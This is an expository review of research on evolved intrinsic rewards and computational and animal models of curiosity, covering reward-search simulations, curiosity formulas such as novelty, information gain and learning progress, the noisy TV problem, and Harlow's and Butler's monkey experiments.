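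These agents could have learned for themselves that water was useful, and water would then have become a secondary reward. But each agent would have had to learn this from scratch, even though it was true in every environment. Each agent did have to learn where the water was, because its location differed between environments.

### The boxes experiment

The next experiment replaces the food and water with two boxes, again in randomly chosen corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half open for one step. The agent must eat during that step, because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one point of fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step.

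The agent uses Q-learning, which applies a version of the earlier learning rule to each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps, with no food in the first half.

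| State of the agent and the boxes | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half open and the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half open and the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
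| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Only the differences between the numbers affect which behaviour is best, so a penalty of −0.01 for opening a box works as a reward when the alternative is −0.05. Suppose a hungry agent ignores the boxes for 100 steps. It collects 100 × −0.05, or −5. If it opens a box on ten of those steps, it collects 90 × −0.05 plus 10 × −0.01, or −4.6, so opening boxes is the best thing it can do when there is no food anywhere.

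The negative numbers also help the agent learn this. Its estimates all start very close to zero. When it tries an action and receives −0.05, the estimate for that action falls below those for actions it hasn't tried, so it tries the others. When it happens to open a box, it receives only −0.01, and its estimates for the steps leading to the box gradually rise above the rest. By the time food appears, the agent has been opening both boxes for thousands of steps, so it only has to learn to eat.

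The best reward function that copied fitness gave −0.01 in every hungry state. This made the agent try different actions too, but in the first half of its life, opening a box earned no more reward than bumping into a wall. It began learning about the boxes only when the food came. Agents with this reward mostly settled beside one box, waiting for it to close so that they could open it again. Agents with the best reward function overall ran back and forth between the two boxes, which produced more food.

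Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat. Singh and colleagues conclude that the best reward function finely balances play and food. The table also shows that play became rewarding even when food was available from the start. In that condition, a half-open box earned a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2, a larger advantage over the other hungry states than in the condition with delayed food. Apparently, even a short delay between an action and its benefit can make the action itself worth rewarding.

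In the second half of these lives, both kinds of agent open boxes and eat, and their behaviour differs only in efficiency, although one finds opening boxes innately rewarding and the other has learned to do it to get food. Their behaviour in the first half clearly distinguishes them. The argument that infants explore too early to have learned the benefits of exploring likewise uses early behaviour to distinguish an innate reward from a learned means.

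### A worm the agent can't see

The agent in the last experiment would keep opening its boxes after it had learned everything about them, so opening a box isn't necessarily curiosity. The other experiment in Singh and colleagues' 2010 paper comes closer to showing a motive for finding things out.

The world is now a 3 by 3 grid that forms three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two, and the agent can't see it without going there. The agent learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model represents the world's state using only what the agent currently observes, so it can't keep track of which corridors the agent has already checked.

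Singh and colleagues made the reward depend on eating and on how long it had been since the agent last took the same action in the same place. They then searched for the best weighting of the two.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on not having done it recently | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
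| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. An agent that moved at random did much better, and one with the best reward function did nearly seven times better than that, because the reward made it search the corridors systematically. Its model still had the flaw, but the reward for doing something new outweighed the false predictions.

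Singh and colleagues conclude from these experiments that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. Selection makes an activity rewarding to the extent that finding it rewarding increases the learner's fitness. Activities with a fairly direct link to fitness, such as sex, count as extrinsically rewarding, and those with a more distant link, such as childhood play, count as intrinsically rewarding. Even sex only predicts reproductive success, so strictly speaking every innate reward is linked to fitness indirectly.

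This is a convincing account of where the two kinds of reward come from, but it doesn't replace the distinction that psychologists make. The continuum measures how directly an activity contributed to fitness, while psychologists are concerned with what the individual is after. An animal can eat just for the sake of eating, although food contributes directly to fitness, and a student can study only to pass an exam, although learning contributes only indirectly.

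### What the experimenters chose

The simulations show that innate rewards for play and exploration can raise fitness, but they are much weaker evidence that evolution would discover such rewards, because Singh and colleagues made most of the discovery themselves. In the boxes experiment, they gave the reward function access to the state of the boxes so that it could encourage playing with them. In the worm experiment, they reasoned in advance that systematic exploration would help, and supplied a measure of how recently the agent had done something. The search then set the weight of this measure.

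They also chose the worlds, setting the probability that an open box would close at a level that made running between the boxes worthwhile. In the boxes experiment, they searched by trying every reward function on a list, without simulating mutation, inheritance or competition between animals. They say they wanted to illustrate a general idea, not to model any particular evolutionary process. Their argument requires only that evolution find reward functions that give an advantage over others, not the very best one.

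Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, removed one of these limits. He used the same food-and-water world but replaced the list with genetic programming, in which small programs vary and the more successful ones produce the next generation. Using the same information about hunger and thirst, the evolved reward functions beat the best one from the exhaustive search. When Niekum added two or four variables containing random numbers, evolution slowed only a little. So selection can apparently pick out useful features from irrelevant ones, at least in a very small world.

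*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulates more of the biology. Agents gain energy from food and use it to move. They die when it runs out, and can also die at random, with a probability that depends on their age and energy. They inherit the weights of their reward function and learn how to behave during their lives. Reward functions persist when the agents that have them survive and reproduce, so the experimenters don't have to score fitness.

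### Exploration without a reward for exploring

Evolution could also have produced exploring animals by having them inherit a high expectation of reward from exploring, with no actual reward behind it. Researchers call a closely related device a shaping reward. It speeds up learning but doesn't change which behaviour is best, and its influence disappears as the learner gains experience. An agent born expecting reward from boxes would open them at first, but each disappointment would lower the expectation. Singh and colleagues point out that in the boxes experiment, the habit could disappear before the food arrived halfway through the agent's life. Animals that keep finding exploration rewarding, even when it brings no further benefit, therefore seem to have more than an inherited expectation.

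An early simulation by Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, came closer to inherited expectations. According to Singh and colleagues, it evolved secondary reward functions directly, whereas their own work evolves primary ones. Ackley and Littman tested whether learning was possible with natural selection as the only feedback. Populations that combined learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more successfully than those with only one of the two. When they ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, it eventually died out.

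What one generation has to learn may become innate in later ones. This is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* explains why it could speed up evolution. When a useful trait needs many genes to fit together, an animal with only some of them normally gains nothing, so selection doesn't favour it. If the animal can learn the rest of the trait, it benefits in its own lifetime, and selection can favour descendants with less left to learn. An inclination to explore could have begun as something each animal learned because it led to food, and later become innate. The learned-means hypothesis could then be true of our distant ancestors and the innate-reward hypothesis true of us.

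A learner with a good memory may need no special reward for exploring. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. In the simplest test, the agent chose repeatedly among three options with unknown rewards. It received no reward for gathering information, yet it collected more reward than two standard methods that have exploration built in. When the experimenters shortened its memory, its total reward fell sharply. This fits the worm experiment, where the reward for doing something new made up for the agent not remembering which corridors it had checked. Exploring is therefore no proof of an innate reward for it, since an animal may explore because it has learned, or evolved, to use what it finds.

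*Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) suggests that evolution may gradually reduce a species' dependence on reward. A reward signal carries very little information because it tells a learner only how well things went. If a mutation lets other information influence learning, selection keeps the change if it helps and removes it if it harms. As helpful changes accumulate, animals would increasingly learn from things other than reward. On this proposal, reward first establishes what is worth learning, and evolution then finds more efficient ways to learn it. If this happened in humans, some lasting concerns might have formed without a reward signal strengthening them, which none of the four hypotheses quite allows for.

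### Learned rewards and more open searches

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues (2019) made the search for reward functions more practical. They gradually adjusted the reward function to improve results over whole lifetimes, whereas earlier work had compared finished candidates. The learned rewards encouraged agents to explore and later to exploit what they had found. Something like curiosity appeared when it was useful for the tasks, which supports the idea that its value depends on the environment.

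Zheng and colleagues found that the learned rewards still worked when they gave the agents different actions or a different learning method, while copying the old behaviour failed. They describe the rewards as knowledge of what to do and the behaviour as knowledge of how to do it. A similar advantage could explain why animals inherit rewards as well as fixed habits. Offspring that have longer legs or face a new kind of prey can't always use their parents' movements, but they can still use a reward for catching food.

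More recent work gives the search more freedom. In *Habitats* (2026), each reward function is a short program that can keep track of earlier events, and only these programs evolve. Each new program trains a new agent from scratch. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evolves how the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic reward changes during training. The best balance may change over an animal's life too, since a reward for play that helps a kitten learn about its world may waste an old cat's time.

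### Reward as a return to balance

A rival tradition bases reward on the state of the body rather than on fitness. It holds that an animal has several drives, each with a set point, the level at which a bodily variable such as temperature or blood sugar should stay, and that the animal finds it rewarding to move back towards these set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) and Juechems and Summerfield (2019) developed modern versions of this idea, which descends from Hull's theory of drives. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, on their definition of reward, seeking reward is equivalent to seeking physiological stability.

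Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, uses a formula of this type, which makes the idea easier to see. Each need h is a number between 0, fully satisfied, and 1. The overall drive V is a weighted sum of the squares of the needs, and the reward is the amount by which it falls:

reward = V(before) − V(after)

If an animal has a single need, hunger, with a weight of 1, a meal that reduces it from 0.8 to 0.3 gives a reward of 0.64 − 0.09, or 0.55. A meal of the same size that reduces it from 0.5 to 0 gives only 0.25, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. But the animal gains nothing by starving first to get a bigger reward. If its hunger rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it loses 0.39 before the meal gives it 0.55. Its total is 0.16, the same as if it had gone straight from 0.5 to 0.3.

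Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think such theories are closer to biology than a reward that an engineer specifies, but object that the theories leave the set points unexplained. Once we know that the body's set point is about 37 degrees, a theory of this kind can explain why a person whose body is at 35 finds a warm room rewarding. It doesn't explain why the set point is 37, and its defenders leave that question to evolution.

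This is a fair objection to a complete theory of motivation, but it makes the two approaches look less like rivals. One describes how the body might calculate reward, and the other describes how selection might choose what goes into the calculation. Curiosity is harder to explain as a bodily need because, as critics of Hull noticed, exploring corrects no known deficit in the body. A defender can add a need for novelty that builds up again after new sights satisfy it. That might describe well how curiosity rises and falls, but "need" would no longer refer to anything that keeps the body alive.

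Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that one reward number can represent everything an animal seeks, since an animal dies if its bodily variables pass certain limits. Suppose an animal gathers food while keeping its average risk of injury at or below 10%. A rich patch carries a 20% risk and a poor patch carries none. If the animal could visit only one, it would have to choose the poor patch. But it can get more food by visiting each half the time, which keeps its average risk at 10%. An animal that maximised a single number would never have to mix the two, because a mixture can't score higher than the better patch alone. Exploring could easily have a limit of this kind.

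Some neuroscientists have proposed that patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete, so that a form of natural selection takes place within a single lifetime. Hamidi and Deacon speculate that these patterns might include reward functions. A person could then acquire a new reward, not just learn to predict an old one, which would make learned values easier to explain. But Hamidi and Deacon offer this as a conceptual possibility, and the older research programme behind it, neural Darwinism, has found few followers.

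Metoyer's study combines an evolutionary search with the bodily formula. His agents had four artificial needs, which they could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door or box. He used two training tasks with keys and locked doors to search for the best settings for how much each need should count, how far each event should satisfy it, and how fast it should return. In the reward function he selected, only the need for new views built up again. The other events gave a reward only once per attempt.

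This reward function also helped on a task that had not been used in the search, where it beat a reward for the task alone, a simple bonus for novelty, and the best candidate from a random search. But the agent solved the new task in only 4 of 20 runs with it, compared with all 20 using a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand, with information about the right key and door. The three best candidates from the more sophisticated search also all did worse when he tested them again, as one would expect if luck had raised their first scores. The same could have happened among the 54,000 reward functions in the boxes experiment, though Singh and colleagues averaged over 200 environments, whereas Metoyer's first scores came from three runs per task.

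Metoyer then added an action that had not existed during the search. It set all the needs to zero without penalty, so the agent received the reward for satisfying them without exploring or opening anything. On one of the training tasks, average success during learning fell from 83% to 14%, lower than for agents with no innate needs. Selection had produced a reward that worked in the world where the search took place but did not protect against a shortcut that appeared later.

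## Formal models of curiosity and what artificial learners do with them

The agents that opened boxes and hunted for worms had rewards suited to their particular worlds. Other researchers have proposed several formulas meant to make an agent explore any world usefully. Each formula is also a theory of what a curious animal or person seeks.

Most of the formulas depend on how well the agent predicts what it will observe. An error in this prediction differs from a reward prediction error, which concerns only the amount of reward. Someone who can't guess the next picture on a screen makes a large error about the picture, but no error about reward if she expects none and gets none.

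### Formulas for a curiosity reward

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulate agents that move between a fixed number of situations and count what follows each action. An agent of this kind estimates the probability that action a in situation s will lead to situation s′ as follows:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = [n(s, a, s′) + 1/N] / [n(s, a) + 1]

n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in situation s, n(s, a, s′) is the number of times this led to s′, and N is the number of situations. At first the agent considers every outcome equally likely. The table gives a simple version of each reward. In it, P̂ stands for the probability the agent had given to the outcome that occurred.

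| Reward | Formula | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −log p(s′), where p(s′) is how often the agent encounters s′ | The agent has rarely been in s′ |
| Surprise | −log P̂ | The agent thought the outcome unlikely |
| Prediction error | e = (observed − predicted)² | The agent's prediction was far off |
| Information gain | Σ P̂(new) × log [P̂(new) / P̂(old)], summed over all outcomes | The outcome changed the agent's estimates a lot |
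| Learning progress | e(earlier) − e(now) | The agent's errors are falling fast |
| Compression progress | C(old) − C(new), where C is the number of bits needed to store the same history | The agent has found a much shorter description of what it has observed |

Surprise and prediction error measure much the same thing, but surprise is used for outcomes with probabilities and prediction error for quantities such as brightness. Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

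Suppose an agent presses a button for the first time, and the press can lead to any of four situations. The agent gives each outcome a probability of 0.25, so whatever happens has a surprise of 2 bits. Its estimate for that outcome then rises to 0.625 and its estimates for the other three fall to 0.125, which is an information gain of about 0.45 bits. If the button always leads to the same situation, both rewards are close to zero after 100 presses. If the button picks an outcome at random, and the first 100 presses happen to produce each one 25 times, the next press still has a surprise of 2 bits. But its information gain is only about 0.0002 bits, because one more press barely changes estimates based on 100 earlier ones.

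### Why a screen of noise attracts some agents

Now suppose an agent can choose between three tasks. It has mastered one, another is random, and it is still learning the third.

| Task | Error earlier | Error now | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Random | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

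Given a random task and a learnable one, an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps choosing the random task, because practice never lowers its error there. An agent rewarded for learning progress chooses the learnable task until its error there stops falling.

Researchers call the first agent's failure the noisy TV problem, because a television showing random static would hold such an agent's attention indefinitely. *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* recounts that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber based the first artificial curiosity on how unpredictable the environment was. He switched to learning progress in a later paper because the earlier agent fixated on such noise.

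Real static is rare, but a learner meets many other things it can't learn to predict. Oudeyer (2018) points out in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an activity can be unlearnable either because it is truly random or because its causes are hidden. A child who can't see the puppeteer may never learn to predict how a puppet will move.

Learning progress avoids this trap but is harder to measure. The agent has to remember its earlier errors and decide how far back to compare. If its error on the random task falls by chance from 0.95 to 0.85, it seems to have made progress of 0.1. Averaging over more attempts makes such mistakes rarer, but the agent then takes longer to notice that it has stopped learning.

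### Schmidhuber on shorter descriptions

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes learning as finding shorter ways to store experience. Schmidhuber's ideal agent keeps its whole history of actions and observations, and a separate program keeps looking for a better way to compress it. The agent's reward is the number of bits each improvement saves.

For example, suppose an agent has seen 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Storing them one by one takes 1,000 bits. Once the agent notices the pattern, it can store an instruction to write "01" 500 times, which might take 50 bits. It then receives a one-time reward of 950 for the bits it saved. A thousand coin tosses would take about 1,000 bits however long the agent studied them, so they would earn it nothing. The agent has to test the old and new methods on the same history, since otherwise it could earn a reward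 just by looking at something simpler.

On this account, a dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring, because the room is already fully compressible and the agent can't compress the noise at all. What counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often each digit follows another, although a short program can generate them. So a mathematician could stay interested for years in a list of numbers that looks like noise to someone else.

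Schmidhuber applies the idea to beauty, science, music and jokes. He equates a thing's beauty with how briefly the observer can describe it, and its interest with how fast that description is getting shorter. A proof can therefore stay beautiful after it stops being interesting. This fits the experience of many people who have reread an old favourite, but his own examples are drawings whose appeal he explains after the fact. He proposed testing whether people find learning most rewarding when their predictions are improving fastest. Poli, Meyer and colleagues later found that people were more likely to stay with a task when they were making more progress on it (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, 2022).

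### Robots that choose what to practise

Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed learning progress as an explanation of curiosity in living things, not just as a method for machines. In their theory, a learner estimates how much progress it would make on each available activity and usually chooses the one with the highest estimate. It sometimes chooses at random, which lets it discover activities it would otherwise overlook.

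They tested this with a four-legged robot on a baby's play mat. The robot could bite a toy elephant, hit a hanging toy with its leg, turn its head and make sounds. A second robot imitated the learner's sounds whenever the learner looked at it while vocalising. The learner couldn't at first predict what any of its movements would do. It started with disorganised movements, then began to explore its types of movement one at a time. Nobody had programmed an order of stages, but Oudeyer reports that in every run the learner's activities became more complex in recognisable stages, and that it discovered both what it could do with objects and how to interact vocally with the other robot.

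In a later experiment, Forestier and colleagues gave a humanoid robot a harder problem. A ball lay out of its reach, but the robot could push a joystick to move a toy crane, which could push the ball. If the robot had been rewarded only for moving the ball, almost every random movement would have earned nothing, and learning would have taken prohibitively long. Instead, it set itself goals, such as moving its hand in some direction or pushing a joystick along some path, and practised those it was improving at fastest. It discovered the joysticks while practising hand movements, then learned to move the crane and finally the ball within a few hours.

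This is good evidence that a learner can acquire a useful skill by ignoring the task the skill is useful for. But the experimenters had arranged the objects so that each skill led to the next, and the robot could already perceive each object's position separately. If none of the skills it could easily learn had brought it closer to moving the ball, following its learning progress might not have helped.

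### Video games, mazes and the noise problem since 2017

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues tried to keep prediction error as the reward while making it less sensitive to noise. In their method, the agent predicts which action it took between two successive views. It can ignore leaves blowing in the background because they don't help with that prediction. According to Oudeyer, this work was among several projects that solved difficult video games with rare rewards, and some of these agents didn't use the game's score.

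The method doesn't obviously help with noise that the agent causes. If pressing a remote control button brings up a random picture, the change shows that the agent pressed the button, so the agent has a reason to keep attending to the screen.

Burda and colleagues followed in 2018 with Random Network Distillation, which rewards an agent less for a situation as the agent returns to it. Ady and colleagues count Burda and colleagues' work among the curiosity-inspired methods that brought record scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for being hard to explore. These results showed that curiosity rewards can be very useful when the score rarely changes. They were weaker evidence about how such rewards handle noise, since a game can be hard to explore without containing a source of noise like a television.

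More recent studies compare several rewards in worlds designed to distinguish them. Gruaz and colleagues wrote a program that generates worlds with different numbers of situations, patterns of connection and amounts of randomness, and tested agents with six rewards in them. Three of the rewards were novelty, surprise and information gain. The fourth was empowerment, which is high where the agent has many different actions with predictable results. The fifth combined surprise with keeping the agent's own choices varied, and the sixth favoured places that are hard to reach from elsewhere.

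They then judged the agents by three possible purposes of curiosity:

| Purpose | Measure | Best reward, with few exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering the world | Share of situations not yet visited | Information gain |
| Understanding the world | Error in the agent's estimated probabilities | Information gain |
| Keeping watch on the world | How evenly the agent visits all situations | Novelty |

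The last purpose matters because the world changes. An agent that explores everything once and then stays in one corner does perfectly on the first measure, but it will miss any food that later appears elsewhere. An agent that sought both novelty and information gain came close to the best result for every purpose in every type of world, and was also very good at collecting ordinary rewards.

Gruaz and colleagues conclude that novelty and information gain may be the two main axes of curious behaviour. This is plausible, but learning progress wasn't among the six rewards they tested, and their agents could recognise every situation perfectly and count every visit. They found that the ranking of the rewards depended heavily on the environment. So the claim that curiosity is the best way to explore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the environment and the purpose of exploring.

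### People in front of a noisy TV

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested whether people have the same problem. Participants moved between 61 pictures by choosing one of three discs below each picture. Six pictures led step by step towards a goal and two were traps. Another 50 formed a random region, where two of the discs always led to another random picture in the region and one led back out. Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters made two of them almost impossible to reach, so everyone kept finding the same one.

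People who had found the 2-franc goal kept looking for something better, and they did much of their searching in the random region. They searched for about as long in the last round as in the second. An agent seeking information gain would have lost interest in the region as it learned that it was random, whereas agents seeking novelty or surprise stay attracted to it. People's behaviour matched the novelty-seeking model, in which the region stays attractive because visits are spread over 50 pictures and each remains fairly unfamiliar.

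Many participants understood where they were. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 people in the analysis correctly reconstructed the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal. But the 2-franc group had a sensible reason to keep looking, since they knew that better goals existed and couldn't rule out finding one in the random region. Some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also explored the region, though less, and this is better evidence for a taste for novelty.

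*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives a less favorable account of information gain, listing it with novelty as a reward that often leaves agents distracted by noise. The two views are compatible. The information gained from each random picture shrinks, but an agent that starts out knowing nothing about a large random region has a lot to learn before it loses interest.

Empowerment avoids this problem because it depends on control. For one step, its formula is:

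empowerment = the largest possible value of H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here H, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits, S′ is the next situation and A is the agent's action. In the middle of a grid, an agent that can move in four directions has an empowerment of 2 bits, because it can reach four places and knows which action leads to which. An agent watching a screen of static has no empowerment, because its actions don't affect what comes next. *From Curiosity to Competence* uses the example of slippery ice, where empowerment is low because the agent can't control where it ends up.

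An agent that seeks control, or empowerment, can also get stuck. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that it could spend its life flipping a switch with many settings. He thinks every reward based on information has a similar weakness, and that the solution probably lies in the environment rather than in the agent. If actions use up energy and an agent with too little energy loses control of its movements, it has to leave the switch to find food. Belikov proposes experiments to test this idea but doesn't report any.

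### Gershman's agent that chooses its own goals

The rewards described so far are formulas that stay fixed for the agent's whole life. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could choose what to find rewarding. His agent first selects a goal, such as the end of a maze. It then gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and learns to reach the goal in the usual way. Gershman calls the agent's rule for selecting goals a "subjective function".

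An agent that selected whatever goal promised the most reward would keep returning to the nearest easy one. Gershman proposes that it should instead select goals by the reward prediction errors it expects along the way:

U = the average of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

Each δ is a reward prediction error. Each error adds an estimate that the next one subtracts, so when the agent adds up the series, every estimate except the first cancels out, which leaves:

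U = V − V̂

V is the discounted reward the agent will get, on average, if it pursues the goal, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of V. The calculation assumes that V̂ stays fixed or changes slowly while the agent adds up the errors.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach, but the agent doesn't expect much | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The same goal after the agent has mastered it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
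| Impossible, as the agent knows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harder than the agent thinks | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

The goal in the first two rows is just as achievable after the agent has mastered it, and reaching it still brings a reward of 1. The agent moves on only because it now fully expects that reward.

The formula also gives the agent little reason to watch static. Suppose it sets itself the goal of seeing a certain pattern that appears at random one time in ten. Once it expects this rate, its good and bad surprises cancel out and U is zero. A reward for the size of the surprises, whether good or bad, would continue, and could also attract the agent to places that keep turning out worse than it expected.

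An agent that chooses its own rewards could cheat by making every situation rewarding. Gershman notes that evolution would presumably remove creatures that enjoyed falling off cliffs, but he also thinks that, under his formula, an agent would not benefit from such self-deception. If every situation is rewarding, the agent soon expects reward everywhere, so V̂ rises to match V and U falls to zero. Learning slowly could keep the agent pleasantly surprised for longer, but it would also make the agent worse at reaching its goals, which lowers V.

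The second part of this argument is less secure. An agent that kept its skill but forgot how well it usually did would have a high V and a low V̂, and could enjoy the same success again and again. Gershman also considers a version that gives some weight to reward itself:

V − (1 − α)V̂

With α at 0.5, the goal in the example scores 0.65 before the agent masters it and 0.4 afterwards. This gives the agent more reason to keep its skills but makes it less likely to try new goals. It would choose a mastered goal that scores 0.4 over a new one with a V of 0.3 and a V̂ of 0, which scores 0.3. Under the original formula, it would choose the new goal.

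It is also unclear how the agent could know U in advance. V̂ is its best estimate of V, so if it knew that V was 0.8, it would already have raised V̂ from 0.3. It could learn from experience that its estimates tend to be too low for certain kinds of goal, such as puzzles slightly harder than the last one. An existing algorithm, Positive Error Bias, similarly learns to predict the errors that each action will produce. But Gershman says his framework isn't fully worked out as a practical algorithm. Nobody yet knows which settings make it work well, whether it can handle a very large number of possible goals, or whether it predicts the goals people choose.

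Gershman does connect the formula with some findings about behaviour. In experiments by Chu and Schulz, most four- and five-year-olds who were told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but children invited to play a game to get a pencil preferred one they had to jump for. Gershman suggests that a child learns more about her own abilities by jumping. The formula also predicts that people will avoid information when they are too optimistic and seek it when they are too pessimistic. He uses this to explain why pigeons sometimes give up food for advance news of it. These explanations fit the results, but he devised them after the experiments, and they depend on assumptions about what the children and pigeons expected.

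If something like this theory is true of people, only the rule for choosing goals would need to be innate. The goals themselves, including a proof about prime numbers, could become rewarding during a person's life without first predicting food or praise. But they would be rewarding only while the person pursued them. The theory explains why someone might take up number theory better than it explains why she would love it for 40 years.

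### Curiosity about one question

Ady and colleagues think that most of this research has modelled the wrong thing. The usual method adds a curiosity reward to the ordinary reward at each step, or replaces the ordinary reward with it:

total reward = Σ γᵏ(R + Rᴵ)  or  Σ γᵏRᴵ

R is the ordinary reward at a given step, Rᴵ is the curiosity reward, and k counts the steps. The curiosity reward makes interesting places attractive, so the agent tends to return to them. But the reader who wonders about the dark stain on the wall wants to know what it is, not to reread the sentence that made her curious. A friend who has read the book could give her the answer just as well, and she stops wanting it as soon as she knows.

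Ady and colleagues give several reasons why an added reward has trouble producing curious behaviour. The agent receives a reward for a new observation only after making it, so the reward can't by itself direct the agent towards something it has never seen. If the reward shrinks with each visit, the agent can use it up just before reaching unexplored territory and then never go back. Reinforcement learning also usually assumes that the same situation will recur, so that the agent can do better next time, whereas someone reading a mystery novel finds out who the murderer is only once.

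This objection is strong against simple novelty bonuses and weaker against some of the other models. Learning progress also disappears when there is nothing more to learn. An agent that can imagine the results of its actions can plan a route to something it has never seen, as Ady and colleagues acknowledge. A programmer can also include what the agent knows in the description of its situation, so that finding out the answer counts as reaching a new situation. These models still lack a way for the agent to represent a question. Learning progress measures improvement at an activity, such as reading detective stories, and doesn't pick out the one fact that would settle who committed the crime.

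Ady and colleagues built a simple agent to show how a few of these properties could work together. It looks for places that make it curious, goes straight to a target that satisfies its curiosity, and then stops seeking that target. They hand-wrote the rules for recognising a question because nobody knows how a machine or a person does this in general.

### From a model that fits to a motive

If a model reproduces curious behaviour, its reward is enough to produce that behaviour, but people may not have the same reward, because different rewards often lead to the same choices. Gruaz and colleagues list experiments in which human behaviour fitted a reward for novelty, surprise, information gain, progress or empowerment. Perhaps people use different rewards in different tasks, or perhaps the rewards lead to similar behaviour in most of the tasks. The world of 61 pictures would have had this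 second problem without its random region, because every type of curiosity reward would have helped people avoid the traps and find a goal.

These models also cannot show whether curiosity is innate, because the programmer builds it in. Schmidhuber's reason for building it in resembles the earlier one for rewarding more than fitness. He argues that a learner with limited computing power and rare rewards would waste too much time finding out for itself whether curiosity is useful. But he assumes that a better understanding of the past always helps, and he explicitly sets aside cases in which curiosity does harm.

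The pleasure hypothesis is even harder to test in this way. Suppose a person's uncertainty about a question falls from 5 bits to 3. One model gives her a reward of 2 for the information. Another gives her a discomfort equal to her uncertainty, and a reward of 2 for the relief. Both models assign the same reward and predict the same choices, although in the first she wants to know and in the second she wants to stop feeling uncomfortable.

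The models make some testable predictions. A learner driven only by progress should abandon a problem when its errors stop falling. The mathematician's bad years don't refute this, since she may still have had small insights. To test the prediction, an observer would need to measure what she was learning without using her persistence as evidence of it.

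## Experiments on curiosity in animals

Animals are better suited than artificial agents to testing whether exploring is rewarding in itself or only because it has led to food. Nobody programs a monkey or a rat to be curious, and experimenters can control much of what it eats and sees from birth.

### Puzzles, views and electrified grids

In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave four rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle in which a hook and a pin held a hinged flap shut. The monkeys got no food or other reward for opening it. They had the puzzle for twelve days, and the experimenters reassembled it after the monkeys took it apart. Four control monkeys had the same puzzle already undone. When the experimenters gave both groups an assembled puzzle, the first group opened it far more efficiently.

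The controls had lived with the same hooks and pins for just as long, so familiarity with the parts can't explain the difference. The first group had learned which steps to take, and something other than food must have reinforced those steps. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, alongside hunger and thirst.

The experimenters then put food in the puzzle, and the monkeys made more mistakes. If they had been working half-heartedly for lack of a proper reward, they should have improved. The food may have spoiled their interest in the puzzle, or it may only have made them too excited to work carefully. Warden (1931), in *Animal Motivation*, had already noted that a badly starved animal can be too agitated to run a maze efficiently. The mistakes show that adding a reward can make a skilled performance worse, but not how much the monkeys cared about the puzzle before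 or afterwards.

In a 1953 experiment, Robert Butler, a psychologist who worked with Harlow, used a view as the reward. A monkey sat in a closed box with two doors, marked with cards of different colours. The door with one colour opened when pushed and gave the monkey a brief look at the room outside, while the other door was locked. The monkeys learned to push the door that opened. A view can therefore strengthen an arbitrary choice, as food does in an ordinary training experiment.

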